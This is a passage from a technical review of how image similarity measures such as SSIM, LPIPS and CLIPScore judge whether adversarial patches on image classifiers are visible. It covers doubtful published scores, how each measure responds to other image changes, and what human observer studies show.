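| A. J. Buckley | 0.41 / 0.91 | 21.59 / 29.66 | 0.56 / 0.11 | 58.1 / 72.2 |
| Aamir Khan | 0.16 / 0.92 | 18.36 / 30.10 | 0.70 / 0.09 | 65.9 / 84.1 |
| Aaron Staton | 0.29 / 0.91 | 19.76 / 29.72 | 0.62 / 0.10 | 57.3 / 78.2 |

The Aamir Khan patches rank worst of the three on local SSIM, SRE and LPIPS but best on every global score. A local SSIM of 0.16 over 14% of a picture should give a global SSIM of no more than about 0.88, even if the rest of the picture matches the original perfectly, but the reported value is 0.92. The local and global SREs should differ by about 8.5 dB, but they differ by 11.7 dB.

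Only local CLIPScore agrees with the global figures. GDPA also had its lowest success rate here, 55.1%, which would fit if it had changed the pictures less than usual. The local SSIM, UIQ, SRE and LPIPS figures may therefore be wrong, or they may come from a different set of patches than the global scores. Dutta and Zhang's published average for GDPA on this victim, a local SSIM of 0.29, includes the 0.16, so the low value is not just a typesetting error in the detailed table. Until someone recalculates the scores, this reversal is poor evidence that CLIPScore and the other measures respond to different things.

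A better-supported disagreement appears when CLIPScore is computed on whole face pictures. In five of the twelve sets of face results, GDPA has the lowest global CLIPScore of the five attacks, between 57.5 and 63.4. Its local CLIPScore in the same sets is between 53 and 57, well above the 36 to 42 for Google Patch and LaVAN. Global SSIM and UIQ rank GDPA third in all five sets. Global LPIPS ranks it third in four and just behind LaVAN in the fifth.

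GDPA's patch thus keeps more of the attacked region's content than an unrelated pattern, but changes CLIP's description of the whole face more. The patch may cover parts of the face that CLIP's description depends on more, or the blended pattern may make the face look like a different kind of picture. Pasting GDPA's pattern and a LaVAN pattern in the same place on the same faces could separate the two explanations.

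On faces, CLIPScore barely separates MPGD from IAP. With Swin Transformer Tiny as the victim, IAP leads in local CLIPScore by 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1 points for the three targets. Its lead in local SSIM is between 0.22 and 0.23 for all three, and its LPIPS is also clearly better. Dutta and Zhang write that the measures they leave to the appendix show similar trends to SSIM and LPIPS. The order does match in most cases, but a lead of 0.1 points is very weak evidence of a similar trend.

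### LPIPS and the victim model

LPIPS and SSIM sometimes rank the victim models differently by how visible the resulting patches are. The table shows MPGD's local scores for ResNet-50 and VGG16. The face scores are averages over the three targets.

| Images | Victim model | SSIM | UIQ | SRE (dB) | CLIPScore | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 25.3 | 76.2 | 0.24 |
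| ImageNet | VGG16 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 26.4 | 73.9 | 0.32 |
| Faces | ResNet-50 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 26.8 | 60.6 | 0.38 |
| Faces | VGG16 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 27.8 | 65.2 | 0.42 |

On ImageNet, patches made to attack VGG16 score slightly better on SSIM, UIQ and SRE than those made to attack ResNet-50, but their LPIPS distance is a third higher. The shared-feature hypothesis would explain this if Dutta and Zhang used the VGG version of LPIPS, because the score would then partly measure how well the attack on VGG16 worked.

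The other results give the hypothesis mixed support. CLIPScore also gets worse on ImageNet, even though CLIP is a different network, trained differently. So a rival explanation is that the patterns that fool VGG16 disturb many networks, perhaps because they are coarser or more regular than those that fool ResNet-50.

When VGG16 is the victim model on faces, CLIPScore improves and only LPIPS clearly worsens, as the shared-feature hypothesis predicts. All three LPIPS values for VGG16 are at least 0.40, and all nine for the other victim models are at most 0.39. But the effect is small. For VGG16 alone, LPIPS ranges from 0.40 to 0.44 across targets, a spread as large as the average difference between VGG16 and ResNet-50. SSIM improves across those three targets while LPIPS worsens, so the two measures can move in opposite directions even when the victim model stays the same. Retraining the victim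 models on faces would also have moved their features away from those in the published version of LPIPS, which could have weakened any shared-feature effect.

To decide between the explanations, one could score the same MPGD patches for all four victims with both the AlexNet and VGG versions of LPIPS. Raw distances from the two versions are not comparable, so the test should compare ratios between victims. In Dutta and Zhang's ImageNet results, the distance for VGG16 patches is 0.32/0.24 = 1.33 times the distance for ResNet-50 patches. If shared features are responsible, the ratio should be clearly above 1 with the VGG version and close to 1 with the AlexNet version. If it is about 1.33 with both, the patterns themselves are more likely to be the cause.

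Adding a version of LPIPS built on ResNet-50 would strengthen the test, since the penalty should move to the patches that target ResNet-50. Dutta and Zhang could rule out the simplest form of the hypothesis without a new experiment by confirming that they used AlexNet, which was not one of the models they attacked.

### How far IAP's design favours its own scores

IAP's lead is partly circular, because the method allows for texture just as SSIM and UIQ do. It does so through a sensitivity value for each pixel:

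Sens = 1 / (σ + λ)

Here σ reflects how much the neighbouring pixels vary, and λ is a small number that prevents division by zero. Smooth places have high sensitivity and busy places have low sensitivity. Dutta and Zhang use this value three times:

1. To place the patch, they add up J / Sens over every possible position, where J is high in areas that support the victim model's correct answer. The position with the highest total wins, so texture counts in its favour.
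2. To penalise visible changes, they multiply the size of each pixel's change by its sensitivity.
3. To update the patch, they divide each pixel's step by its sensitivity, so busy places change faster.

When λ is negligible, a pixel with σ = 4 has a step four times as large as a pixel with σ = 1 for the same gradient and brightness, and its penalty per level of change is a quarter as large. Both the placement and the distribution of the changes therefore improve the SSIM and UIQ scores.

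The update rule creates a second overlap. Each step multiplies all three colour values of a pixel by the same factor. A pixel of (200, 100, 50) might become (220, 110, 55), which is brighter but has the same base colour. The same 10% step changes a dark pixel of (20, 10, 5) by at most two levels, and a black pixel cannot change. SSIM and SRE penalise changes most heavily in dark regions, where IAP makes its smallest changes.

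The circularity is only partial. One reason is that IAP's sensitivity value differs from SSIM's variance at edges. IAP uses the smaller of the horizontal and vertical variation, so a straight vertical edge between two plain surfaces counts as sensitive. SSIM treats the same edge as texture and penalizes errors near it less. IAP is closer to human vision in this respect.

The penalty on visible changes also has almost no effect. Across the weights Dutta and Zhang tried, from 0 to 13, local SSIM hardly moved and local LPIPS stayed between 0.108 and 0.111. Turning the penalty off gave results nearly as good as the best setting.

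The update rule matters far more. Replacing it with the standard Adam optimiser lowered local SSIM from 0.97 to 0.13 and local CLIPScore from 89 to 36, and raised local LPIPS from 0.07 to 0.66. But this removed the colour rule, the texture adjustment and the link to brightness all at once, so it can't show how much of the gain comes from features that SSIM rewards.

SRE is the best check among the statistical measures because it does not account for texture. IAP still scores better than MPGD on SRE in all sixteen sets of results, by 1.6 to 6.2 dB, so it either makes smaller changes on average or works in brighter regions. Brightness alone is unlikely to explain the 6.2 dB difference, because IAP's regions would have to be about twice as bright.

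Dutta and Zhang's scores suggest that IAP's typical pixel change is often smaller than MPGD's, even though MPGD has a strict limit and IAP may change some individual pixels by more. This is surprising, because they argue that targeted patches need large changes and that busy places can hide them. Part of IAP's advantage may come from changing the picture less, which requires no masking. The distribution of pixel changes for both attacks would show whether this is so.

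The learned measures give some further support, since IAP's design uses neither LPIPS nor CLIP. However, the effect of placement remains unresolved because the ablation tables vary the patch size, penalty, optimiser and number of steps, but not the position. Placing MPGD's patches at IAP's positions would show how much of the difference in SSIM comes from the background and how much from the attack.

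### Doubtful entries

Several published scores look like copying or typing errors, and some would change the rankings if taken literally.

Two of GDPA's global SREs repeat its local CLIPScores. Both are in the face results with Aamir Khan as the target, one with VGG16 as the victim and the other with ResNet-50. Taken literally, these SREs would put GDPA more than 15 dB ahead of IAP, but GDPA is well behind on every other measure in those results.

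The local LPIPS of 0.024 for IAP's 6% patch appears again in the experiment on the number of update steps, where the patch also covers 6%. LPIPS there is 0.223 after 500 steps, 0.024 after both 1,000 and 1,500, and 0.246 after 2,000. The neighbouring values suggest that the true figure is about 0.24. If 0.024 were correct, the 6% patch would score better on LPIPS than the 14% patch, which has a value of 0.070, even though the larger patch scores better on every other local measure.

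Google Patch's face results contain several duplicate scores. With ResNet-50 as the victim, all ten similarity scores are identical for the targets A. J. Buckley and Aaron Staton, although the reported success rates are 98.0% and 80.3%. Two patches with different targets are very unlikely to match to the last decimal place. A global CLIPScore of 63.13 also appears in four sets of Google Patch results, one of them with a different victim model.

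The success rate of 80.3% is doubtful. Averaging it with the rates for the other two targets, 98.0% and 99.5%, gives 92.6%, but Dutta and Zhang report an average of 97.73% with a spread of 1.56 points. Replacing 80.3% with 95.7% would reproduce both published figures.

These errors mostly affect the weaker attacks. The main comparison between IAP and MPGD does not depend on the doubtful entries, and the human study tested the same two attacks.

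## How the measures respond to other kinds of image change

The attacks in Dutta and Zhang's comparison differ in too many ways for their scores to show which kind of change affects which measure. Other researchers have altered pictures in one controlled way at a time, for instance by compressing, tinting, shifting or rotating them. None of these tests used patches. All but one, which changed a single pixel, altered the whole picture, so dilution does not affect their scores.

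### Compression and noise

Two kinds of faint noise can have similar SSIM scores but substantially different LPIPS distances. Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer (2026), in *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples*, added noise to AI-generated pictures so that detectors would classify them as photographs. These detectors use an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture and then rebuilds it, and treat a close match between the picture and its rebuilt copy as a sign that the picture is AI-generated. One version of the noise disturbed the compressed form, and the other increased the LPIPS distance between the picture and its rebuilt copy. With every change limited to 3/255, both versions had an SSIM of about 0.96 against the unaltered pictures, but LPIPS was about 0.24 for the first and 0.38 for the second.

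The limit nearly fixes the SSIM value. If every pixel changes by the full three levels, the MSE is 9. Noise unrelated to the picture then lowers a window's SSIM only to 1 − 9/(100 + 109 + 58.5) = 0.97 where the texture has a standard deviation of 10, and to 0.87 on a flat surface. The SSIM values for two kinds of noise this faint can therefore differ only slightly.

LPIPS can vary more because it depends on the pattern of the noise as well as its strength. The second version also used LPIPS to create the noise, by increasing the distance between the noisy image and the autoencoder's rebuilt copy. The autoencoder probably failed to reproduce the noise, so the distance from the original would have grown too. The LPIPS value of 0.38 may therefore mostly reflect how strongly the attack targeted the features that LPIPS uses. Demchenko and colleagues call the first version reasonably imperceptible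 and the second more apparent, but they report no test with observers, so the study can't establish whether SSIM understated a visible difference or LPIPS overstated an invisible one.

JPEG compression had lower LPIPS values than the attacks, although Demchenko and colleagues describe its artefacts as significant. This may be because the LPIPS weights were set using people's judgements of which of two altered images, some of them compressed, looked closer to the original. The closer image could still look damaged, so a low LPIPS value for a JPEG may correctly indicate similarity to the original without meaning that the damage is hard to see.

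The strength of the noise also affects how closely the two measures agree. *Evaluating Adversarial Protections for Diffusion Personalization* (Ye, Chen and Wang, 2025) compares eight kinds of noise that people can add to their photographs to stop image generators from imitating them. The table gives the scores for five of these kinds on 200 face photographs, at two noise limits.

| Method | SSIM at 4/255 | LPIPS at 4/255 | SSIM at 16/255 | LPIPS at 16/255 |
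|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaCloak | 0.968 | 0.064 | 0.640 | 0.444 |
| AdvDM | 0.959 | 0.080 | 0.619 | 0.430 |
| PhotoGuard | 0.953 | 0.068 | 0.595 | 0.433 |
| SimAC | 0.943 | 0.089 | 0.650 | 0.389 |
| FSGM | 0.934 | 0.120 | 0.692 | 0.412 |

At a perturbation limit of 4/255, MetaCloak ranks first of the eight methods on both SSIM and LPIPS, and FSGM ranks seventh on both. At 16/255, MetaCloak drops to third on SSIM and sixth on LPIPS. FSGM now ranks first on SSIM, PSNR and CIEDE2000 (a formula for visible colour differences), while SimAC ranks first on LPIPS. A ranking at one limit therefore may not hold at another.

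At a pixel limit of 16/255, all eight methods have an SSIM between 0.60 and 0.69 and an LPIPS between 0.39 and 0.46. MPGD's patches on faces, which have the same limit, have nearly the same local scores. This suggests that local and whole-image scores are roughly comparable for similar noise, although the image sizes differ and the LPIPS versions may too.

### Colour

Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-I2V*, argue that SSIM penalises colour changes too heavily. Their method alters a photograph so that video generators cannot animate it convincingly. It works partly in Lab, a colour space that separates lightness (L) from a green–red axis (a) and a blue–yellow axis (b), where it changes only a and b. Of the six methods compared, theirs had the lowest SSIM, 0.80 against 0.82 to 0.86 for the others, and the second-lowest PSNR, but its LPIPS of 0.200 was the third best. Vu and colleagues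 explain that people notice Lab changes less, but that these changes cause large differences in the red, green and blue values, which SSIM and PSNR penalise.

They offer this explanation for their own lower scores but did not test it with observers. It also works only if they computed SSIM on the colour channels. Changing a and b doesn't affect lightness, so SSIM computed on a greyscale version of the image should barely change.

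The method also adds noise to the picture's coarse patterns, which can alter brightness as well as colour. As printed, the algorithm then keeps only the coarsest 25% of the frequency components before limiting the change in each colour value to 16 levels. If the program does the same, it blurs fine detail, which lowers SSIM regardless of any colour change. Scoring a version that changes only a and b would separate these effects.

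The method optimises LPIPS as one of its terms, so the LPIPS score is not an independent check either. The sign in the printed formula would push LPIPS up, but it may be a misprint, so it's unclear whether the optimisation helped or hurt the score.

Some independent evidence comes from an experiment in *Invariance of deep image quality metrics to affine transformations* (Alabau-Bosque, Daudén-Oliver and colleagues, 2024) that used tints to simulate changes in the colour of the light falling on a scene. Observers saw each altered picture beside its original and tried to pick the altered one. The threshold was the change at which they were right 75% of the time. Tints needed more pixel error to reach this threshold than rotations, shifts or enlargements did, and yellow–blue tints needed the most. This fits the idea that a colour change can be large in pixel values and still hard to see. But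 these tints were even across the whole picture, and fine coloured noise may behave differently.

In the same study, LPIPS showed no sign of handling colour better than SSIM. Alabau-Bosque and colleagues calculated which tints would count as invisible under each measure and compared them with the tints that people failed to notice. On ImageNet photographs, the average mismatch, in the units of a standard colour chart, was 0.02 for both SSIM and LPIPS and 0.008 for plain pixel error. The uncertainties are about as large as the values, so even plain pixel error's advantage is doubtful.

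### Small shifts and rotations

A one-pixel shift is hard to see but can distort the score of any measure that compares pixels at fixed positions. Ghildyal and Liu (2022), in *Shift-tolerant Perceptual Similarity Metric*, showed 30 people pairs of 256 × 256 pixel pictures and asked whether they were the same. With a one-pixel shift, 80.7% of the answers were "same", compared with 93.3% for identical pictures. The participants knew that some pictures might be shifted, which probably made them more alert than an ordinary viewer.

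Ghildyal and Liu compared two distorted versions of an image with the original and noted which version each measure scored as closer. They then shifted both distorted versions by a few pixels and counted how often the ranking reversed. The last four columns give the share of rankings that reversed for SSIM and for LPIPS with AlexNet.

| Shift | People who said "same" | SSIM, 64-pixel pictures | LPIPS, 64-pixel pictures | SSIM, 256-pixel pictures | LPIPS, 256-pixel pictures |
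|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 pixel | 80.7% | 13.1% | 6.8% | 3.2% | 2.8% |
| 2 pixels | 56.0% | 25.5% | 8.9% | 7.2% | 3.4% |
| 3 pixels | 34.7% | 32.7% | 9.7% | 13.7% | 3.8% |

SSIM gets worse with every extra pixel of shift because fine texture no longer lines up and the covariance falls. LPIPS changes less, probably because its deeper features cover large areas that still overlap almost completely after a small shift. Picture size also matters, since three pixels are nearly 5% of the width of a small picture but only about 1% of a large one. CW-SSIM, a variant designed to tolerate small movements, reduced the reversals in small pictures only to between 11% and 23%.

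*An Unsupervised Information-Theoretic Perceptual Quality Metric* (2020), by Bhardwaj and colleagues, reports a similar gap on 64-pixel pictures. They tested how well each measure predicted whether people would call two pictures the same. A two-pixel shift lowered the accuracy of MS-SSIM, which computes SSIM at several scales, by about 18 points. LPIPS lost about 7 points without the learned channel weights and 3 with them. They assumed that the shifts would not have changed people's answers, which is reasonable for one pixel but doubtful for two, since 44% of responses to two-pixel shifts in Ghildyal and Liu's study were "different", even though the pictures were larger.

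Rotation gives a less favourable picture of LPIPS. Alabau-Bosque and colleagues used a public collection of rated images to convert every measure to a common scale, and they found the point on that scale where people start to see a difference. They then calculated how far a photograph must move before each measure reaches that point. These are their results for ImageNet, with LPIPS built on VGG:

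| Change | Threshold for people | Threshold for SSIM | Threshold for LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 3.6° | 0.15° | 0.15° |
| Shift, in degrees of the visual field | 0.23° | 0.033° | 0.05° |
| Enlargement | 3% | 0.7% | 0.9% |

A rotation of 0.15° moves a point 250 pixels from the centre by about two-thirds of a pixel. By this calculation, it changes either measure as much as a compression flaw or noise that people can just see. The exact ratio of 24 between the human threshold and those of the measures is less certain, because observers had to say which picture was altered, and someone may see that two pictures are tilted differently without knowing which is the original. The result also depends on the images. For handwritten digits, the thresholds were 2.9° for SSIM and 3.7° for LPIPS, close to the human threshold.

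LPIPS does better in the reversal test than in the threshold test because the reversal test depends only on the order of the scores. If a small movement raises the LPIPS of both distorted versions by about the same amount, their order stays the same even though both scores are now misleading. The threshold test is more relevant to a claim of invisibility, which relies on the score itself. Patch attacks on digital files leave the rest of the picture in place, so misalignment seldom affects their scores. Misalignment matters when someone photographs a printed patch or resizes only one of the pictures, because a poor score may then reflect a movement that nobody would notice.

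Learned features need not have this weakness. Ghildyal and Liu traced much of it to the way networks skip positions as they shrink a picture. They made the network blur its features before discarding any and skip fewer positions. In large pictures, reversals after a one-pixel shift fell to 0.7%, from 2.6% for an LPIPS they had retrained. Agreement with human choices hardly changed, at 70.4% compared with 70.5%.

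### Changes aimed at the measure itself

A change designed to disturb a measure can affect it far more than a shift or tint does, while altering the image less. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) examined cases where a measure had agreed with people about which of two distorted images was closer to an original. Noise meant to be imperceptible reversed about 80% of these choices for LPIPS, and about 30% for L2 and for DISTS, which applies an SSIM-like formula to VGG features.

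Changing a single pixel reversed 82% of the choices for the AlexNet version of LPIPS but only 18% for SSIM. SSIM's averaging, which hides small patches, probably helps here. In a 64 × 64 picture, one pixel lies in at most 121 of the 2,916 windows, or 4%, so it can barely change the average. In AlexNet, the same pixel can affect deep features across the whole picture.

CLIP does no better. Croce and colleagues changed the original image by at most 4/255, but not the two versions being compared with it. For the ordinary ViT-B/32 network, agreement with people fell to 0% on both collections of human judgements, NIGHTS and BAPPS. Guessing would score 50%, so the changes reversed practically every correct choice.

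*LipSim* (2023) reports a similar collapse for DreamSim, a measure that combines two CLIP networks with a DINO network and is trained on human judgements. DreamSim's accuracy halved after a change with an L2 size of 0.5 and fell to zero at 2.0. With pixel values from 0 to 1, a change of size 0.5 spread evenly over a 224 × 224 colour picture shifts each colour value by about a third of one level on the 0–255 scale.

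These tests mostly show that an invisible change can worsen a score. A measure would support a false claim of invisibility if it made the opposite error and gave a good score to pictures that look different. Croce and colleagues came closer to testing this with a filter that gives each picture the label of the most similar picture in a labelled collection. With ordinary CLIP, the filter recognised 91.6% of pornographic pictures. After changes of at most 8/255, it recognised 4.2% and labelled 89.0% as harmless. By CLIP's cosine, the altered pictures had become more similar to unrelated harmless pictures than to other pornographic ones. This did not require the near-perfect cosine that an invisible patch should have, so the test does not show how easily an attacker could reach such a cosine with a visible patch.

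### What hardened versions gain and cost

Several groups have trained measures to resist adversarial changes. *R-LPIPS* (2023), by Ghazanfari and colleagues, describes a version of LPIPS trained on attacked pictures. LipSim, also by Ghazanfari and colleagues, is a copy of DreamSim built with a mathematical guarantee that its features never move further than the picture does in L2 distance, so a small change to the picture can't cause a large change in the features. Croce and colleagues trained CLIP to resist attacks in two ways. One kept the embedding of an attacked picture close to the original CLIP embedding, and the other used ImageNet's category labels.

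The table shows each measure's percentage agreement with people before and after an attack limited to 4/255. Both robust CLIP rows use ViT-B/32, and the LipSim row shows the most resistant of three versions on NIGHTS.

| Measure | NIGHTS | NIGHTS, attacked | BAPPS | BAPPS, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 85.1 | 0.0 | 69.1 | 0.0 |
| DreamSim | 96.2 | 0.5 | 73.1 | 0.0 |
| R-LPIPS | 71.6 | 16.2 | 72.8 | 7.0 |
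| LipSim | 85.1 | 32.8 | 73.1 | 7.0 |
| Robust CLIP, trained on embeddings | 91.1 | 71.8 | 74.1 | 20.3 |
| Robust CLIP, trained on labels | 91.0 | 79.1 | 74.1 | 29.2 |

On NIGHTS, robust CLIP keeps most of its accuracy under attack. On BAPPS, every hardened measure still falls well below the 50% that guessing would give. BAPPS contains many close calls, which a small push can reverse. It is also the more relevant collection for patches, because its noise, blur and similar distortions are more like the changes that a subtle patch makes. (R-LPIPS and LipSim also have identical BAPPS scores under a second type of attack, so one pair of figures may be a copying error.)

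Croce and colleagues say that R-LPIPS and LipSim are more resistant but lose significant ordinary accuracy. This is clearly true of LipSim, which scores 85.1% on NIGHTS against DreamSim's 96.2%. The evidence is weaker for R-LPIPS, because the comparison doesn't include ordinary LPIPS. Ghildyal and Liu measured 69.8% for ordinary LPIPS on BAPPS, below the 72.8% for R-LPIPS, although the two groups may not have calculated the figure in exactly the same way.

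Hardening CLIP made it agree better with people on unattacked pictures, but less accurate at naming what pictures show, on ImageNet and 13 other collections. The loss of accuracy in other tasks depends on the training. The pornography filter recognised 89.4% of harmless pictures with ordinary CLIP, 88.6% with the version trained on embeddings and 74.2% with the one trained on labels. After the attack, it recognised 75.0% of pornographic pictures with the version trained on embeddings, compared with 4.2% with ordinary CLIP. The filter figures all come from a convolutional version of CLIP, not ViT-B/32.

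### Measures that help to make the patch

If an attacker uses a measure to design a patch, a good score on that measure is weak evidence that people can't see the patch. An 84 × 84 pixel colour patch has 21,168 values to adjust. A search that rewards a low LPIPS will favour faint patches, but also visible patches whose LPIPS is wrongly low. Without the search, such patches would turn up only by chance. Both kinds have a low LPIPS, so the final score can't be used to distinguish them.

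Using a measure to design an attack can substantially change the score on that measure. Demchenko and colleagues' two kinds of noise had the same pixel limit and nearly the same SSIM, but LPIPS was more than 50% higher for the noise designed using LPIPS. A patch designed to lower LPIPS could have the opposite effect, again with little change in SSIM.

A measure gives better evidence of a patch's imperceptibility if it was not used to design the patch, and better still if it works on different principles from the measures that were. By this standard, the LPIPS and CLIPScore values of Dutta and Zhang's patches are stronger evidence than their SSIM and UIQ values. Replacing LPIPS with R-LPIPS in the design process would make the measure's errors harder to exploit, but the BAPPS results suggest that many would remain.

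## What human observers see

Researchers ask people at least three questions about altered images, and a measure that predicts the answers to one may not predict the answers to another. In a comparison task, people see an original and two altered versions and say which is closer to the original. In a detection task, they say whether two images differ, or pick out the altered one. This task tests whether a patch is imperceptible in the strict sense. In a rating task, they grade how bad, conspicuous or unnatural a change looks.

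Most of the evidence for the five measures comes from people's ratings and comparisons. Wang and colleagues tested SSIM and UIQ against ratings of compressed photographs, and Zhang and colleagues trained LPIPS on comparisons. Hessel and colleagues checked CLIPScore against ratings of captions, while Croce and colleagues tested CLIP's image features on comparisons. SRE has the least support because it comes from satellite research on reconstruction errors, not on what people see.

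### The comparisons behind LPIPS

LPIPS is based on BAPPS, a dataset of human judgements of 64 × 64 pixel image squares. Zhang and colleagues chose small squares so that people would attend to noise, blur and texture rather than to what a picture shows. An 84 × 84 pixel patch is not much larger, so local LPIPS matches the BAPPS conditions more closely than global LPIPS does. But people in the BAPPS tests never saw a square in its surroundings, so the data don't measure how noticeable the seams are between a patch and the image around it.

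The collection includes more than 400 kinds of distortion. Twenty are basic operations such as blurring, 308 are combinations of these, and 96 come from small networks that rebuild a picture imperfectly. Zhang and colleagues also added the output of real software that enlarges, deblurs or colours pictures, or that creates new video frames. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, made about 484,000 comparisons and spent about three seconds on each.

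Five people judged each test case. If four of them chose the left version, a measure that agrees with them scores 0.8, and one that disagrees scores 0.2. Another person would score 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68 on average, because that person has an 80% chance of choosing left. Random choices score 0.5 on average. The table gives the average scores as percentages, using the AlexNet version of LPIPS.

| | Basic distortions | Distortions made by networks | Output of real software | All six test sets |
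|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 80.8 | 84.4 | 69.5 | 73.9 |
| LPIPS | 73.9 | 83.4 | 65.3 | 69.8 |
| SSIM | 60.3 | 79.1 | 59.8 | 63.1 |
| Plain pixel error (L2) | 59.9 | 77.8 | 60.3 | 63.2 |

SSIM does no better overall than plain pixel error, the measure it was meant to improve on. It falls furthest behind human observers on the basic distortions, which include shifts and warps that SSIM was not designed to handle. LPIPS does much better than SSIM on these, but its channel weights were trained on the same kinds of distortion. On the output of real software, which was not in that training, LPIPS leads SSIM by 5.5 points.

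Zhang and colleagues also examined image pairs where SSIM disagreed with BiGAN, a network trained without labels. When SSIM was high but BiGAN's features were far apart, the altered image generally contained some blur. For correlated noise, in which neighbouring pixels change together, BiGAN's distance was smaller than SSIM would suggest. An attack that slightly blurs the image under its patch could therefore score better on SSIM than on a learned measure.

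### Whether people notice any difference

In a comparison task, people can decide for themselves which aspect of similarity matters. Zhang and colleagues therefore added a detection task, in which each answer is either right or wrong. Participants saw two images for one second each, separated by a quarter-second gap, and said whether they were the same. The task collected three answers for each of 9,600 distorted squares.

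Participants answered "same" for 27.9% of the distorted pairs. Each participant also saw 40 check pairs, 32 identical and 8 with heavy noise, and overall they answered "same" for 70.4% of these. Even if nobody called a noisy pair "same", participants recognised at most 88% of the identical pairs and wrongly reported a difference in at least 12%. A detection rate is hard to interpret without a false-alarm rate like this one.

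Zhang and colleagues scored each measure on this task by sorting the pairs by the distance it assigned them and checking whether the pairs that people confuse came first. A perfect order scores 100, and a random order scores roughly the percentage of pairs that people confuse, about 28 here. Across the networks and measures they tried, results on the comparison and detection tasks had a correlation of 0.93. This gives LPIPS some support as a predictor of detection, but the correlation is across measures and does not establish a score below which people can no longer see a difference.

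### Linear prediction and better classifiers

Severo, Theis and Ballé (2023), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Linear Prediction as a Perceptual Metric*, question whether a perceptual measure needs a trained network at all. Their measure, LASI, uses a technique from image compression:

1. Go through the image in reading order and, at each pixel, take 12 nearby values that come earlier.
2. Find the 12 weights that would have best predicted the earlier pixels from their own neighbours, giving more importance to pixels close by.
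3. Do the same for the altered image.
4. At each pixel, measure the distance between the two lists of weights, and average these distances over the image.

In a picture of vertical stripes, for example, the pixel directly above predicts a pixel well and so receives a large weight. Noise makes every neighbour less reliable, which changes the weights. The procedure does not depend on training data or human judgements.

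LASI averages 68.4 over the six BAPPS comparison sets, close to LPIPS at 69.8, and sometimes does better than LPIPS on detection. The table includes MS-SSIM, a multi-scale version of SSIM, and PIM, which Bhardwaj and colleagues trained without human judgements.

| Measure | Comparison, basic distortions | Detection, basic distortions | Detection, distortions made by networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 59.9 | 33.7 | 58.2 |
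| MS-SSIM | 61.2 | 36.2 | 63.8 |
| LPIPS | 79.3 | 51.9 | 67.9 |
| PIM | 75.7 | 57.8 | 60.1 |
| LASI | 73.8 | 55.9 | 63.2 |

On the basic distortions, LPIPS is best at comparison but only third at detection, so the general correlation between the two tasks is not enough to decide which measure to use for a claim of invisibility. Part of this difference in rank may come from the version of LPIPS used. Severo and colleagues took the best LPIPS result for each kind of comparison but copied the detection figures from Bhardwaj's paper, which may have used a different version. Their table also probably contains a misprint. It lists an LPIPS score of 81.4 on enlarged pictures, but a measure that always matched the majority of people's choices would score only 80.1.

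A measure can have a good average on BAPPS and still completely miss a particular kind of change. LASI, for example, can miss a change in brightness. Doubling every pixel value doubles both the neighbours and the value to be predicted, so the best weights stay the same. If no pixel reaches the maximum, LASI gives a distance of zero between a picture and a copy twice as bright. Severo and colleagues also searched for image pairs on which LASI and LPIPS disagreed, and found failures in both measures.

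Using a more accurate classifier inside LPIPS does not help either. In *Do better ImageNet classifiers assess perceptual similarity better?*, Kumar, Houlsby and colleagues (2022) trained 722 networks to classify small ImageNet pictures and computed the LPIPS distance from each, without learned channel weights. Agreement with people on BAPPS rose with classification accuracy up to a point, then fell. It was highest for networks that classified only 20% to 40% of the pictures correctly.

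ResNet-18 classified 52.0% of the pictures correctly and scored 68.5 on BAPPS, while EfficientNet-B5 classified 66.3% correctly but scored only 67.2. Both scored below the older AlexNet, at 68.9. A few very shallow networks that Kumar and colleagues stopped training early scored as high as 70.2, which matched the best versions of LPIPS trained directly on human judgements. These differences are small, but so is the useful range, since a network with random weights already scores 64.3.

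Kumar and colleagues did not find the cause. They found no correlation between a network's sensitivity to distortions and its BAPPS score, which does not support the natural guess that better classifiers learn to ignore noise and blur because these rarely change what a picture shows. Researchers who replace AlexNet with a newer network in LPIPS cannot assume that they now have a better model of human vision.

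### Models that predict where a difference is visible

Vision scientists have also built models that predict detection directly. HDR-VDP, by Mantiuk and colleagues, estimates how likely an observer is to notice a difference between two images at each position, given the display's brightness and the viewing distance. It models effects such as contrast sensitivity and masking. The resulting map would suit a patch because a researcher could report the highest probability inside the patch or along its seam without averaging in the unaltered pixels.

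Viewing distance changes how fine a pattern looks. On a screen with 40 pixels per degree of the visual field, the finest stripes it can show have 20 light–dark cycles per degree. If the viewer moves to half the distance, the same stripes have 10 cycles per degree, which people see much more easily. Pixel-sized noise that is invisible at one distance can therefore be visible from closer up, but none of the five measures takes distance into account.

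On BAPPS, HDR-VDP scored 61.4, below plain pixel error. This is weak evidence against using it for patches, because in most BAPPS test cases observers judge which of two distortions is smaller, and the distortions are often visible. If an observer would almost certainly notice both, a model of detection has little basis for ranking them. Mechanical Turk workers also used their own screens at unknown distances, so the correct viewing conditions could not have been entered into the model. Dutta and Zhang do not report results from such a model for their patches, and comparing them with their user test would be informative.

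### The user test of IAP and MPGD

Dutta and Zhang tested whether people could detect adversarial patches. All 28 participants had a background in machine learning, and 82% were familiar with adversarial examples. Each saw 20 clean images paired with their altered versions, ten attacked with MPGD and ten with IAP. For each pair, participants could answer that the left image was adversarial, that the right one was, that both looked clean, or that both looked adversarial.

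Participants correctly picked out 4.2% of the IAP images and 94.5% of the MPGD images, or roughly 12 and 265 correct answers out of 280 for each attack. Neither percentage gives a whole number of answers out of 280, so a few answers may be missing. MPGD's patches had a global SSIM of about 0.95 on ImageNet, which looks close to perfect. If the test images were typical of those in the main comparison, these observers noticed the change despite the high score.

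The 4.2% result can't be compared with a single guessing rate, because observers could avoid choosing between left and right. In a forced choice between the two, people who see nothing are right 50% of the time. In this test, they are right 0% of the time if they answer "both look clean" and 25% of the time if they pick among the four answers at random.

A cautious observer could also have partial information that the test does not record. Suppose an observer's vague feeling about which image is altered is right 70% of the time. If this person answers "both look clean" whenever unsure, the test counts no detections, but a forced choice would give 70% correct. The published figure of 4.2% is consistent with both this case and one in which the 4.2% were genuine detections and everyone else saw nothing, which would give about 52% correct on a forced choice.

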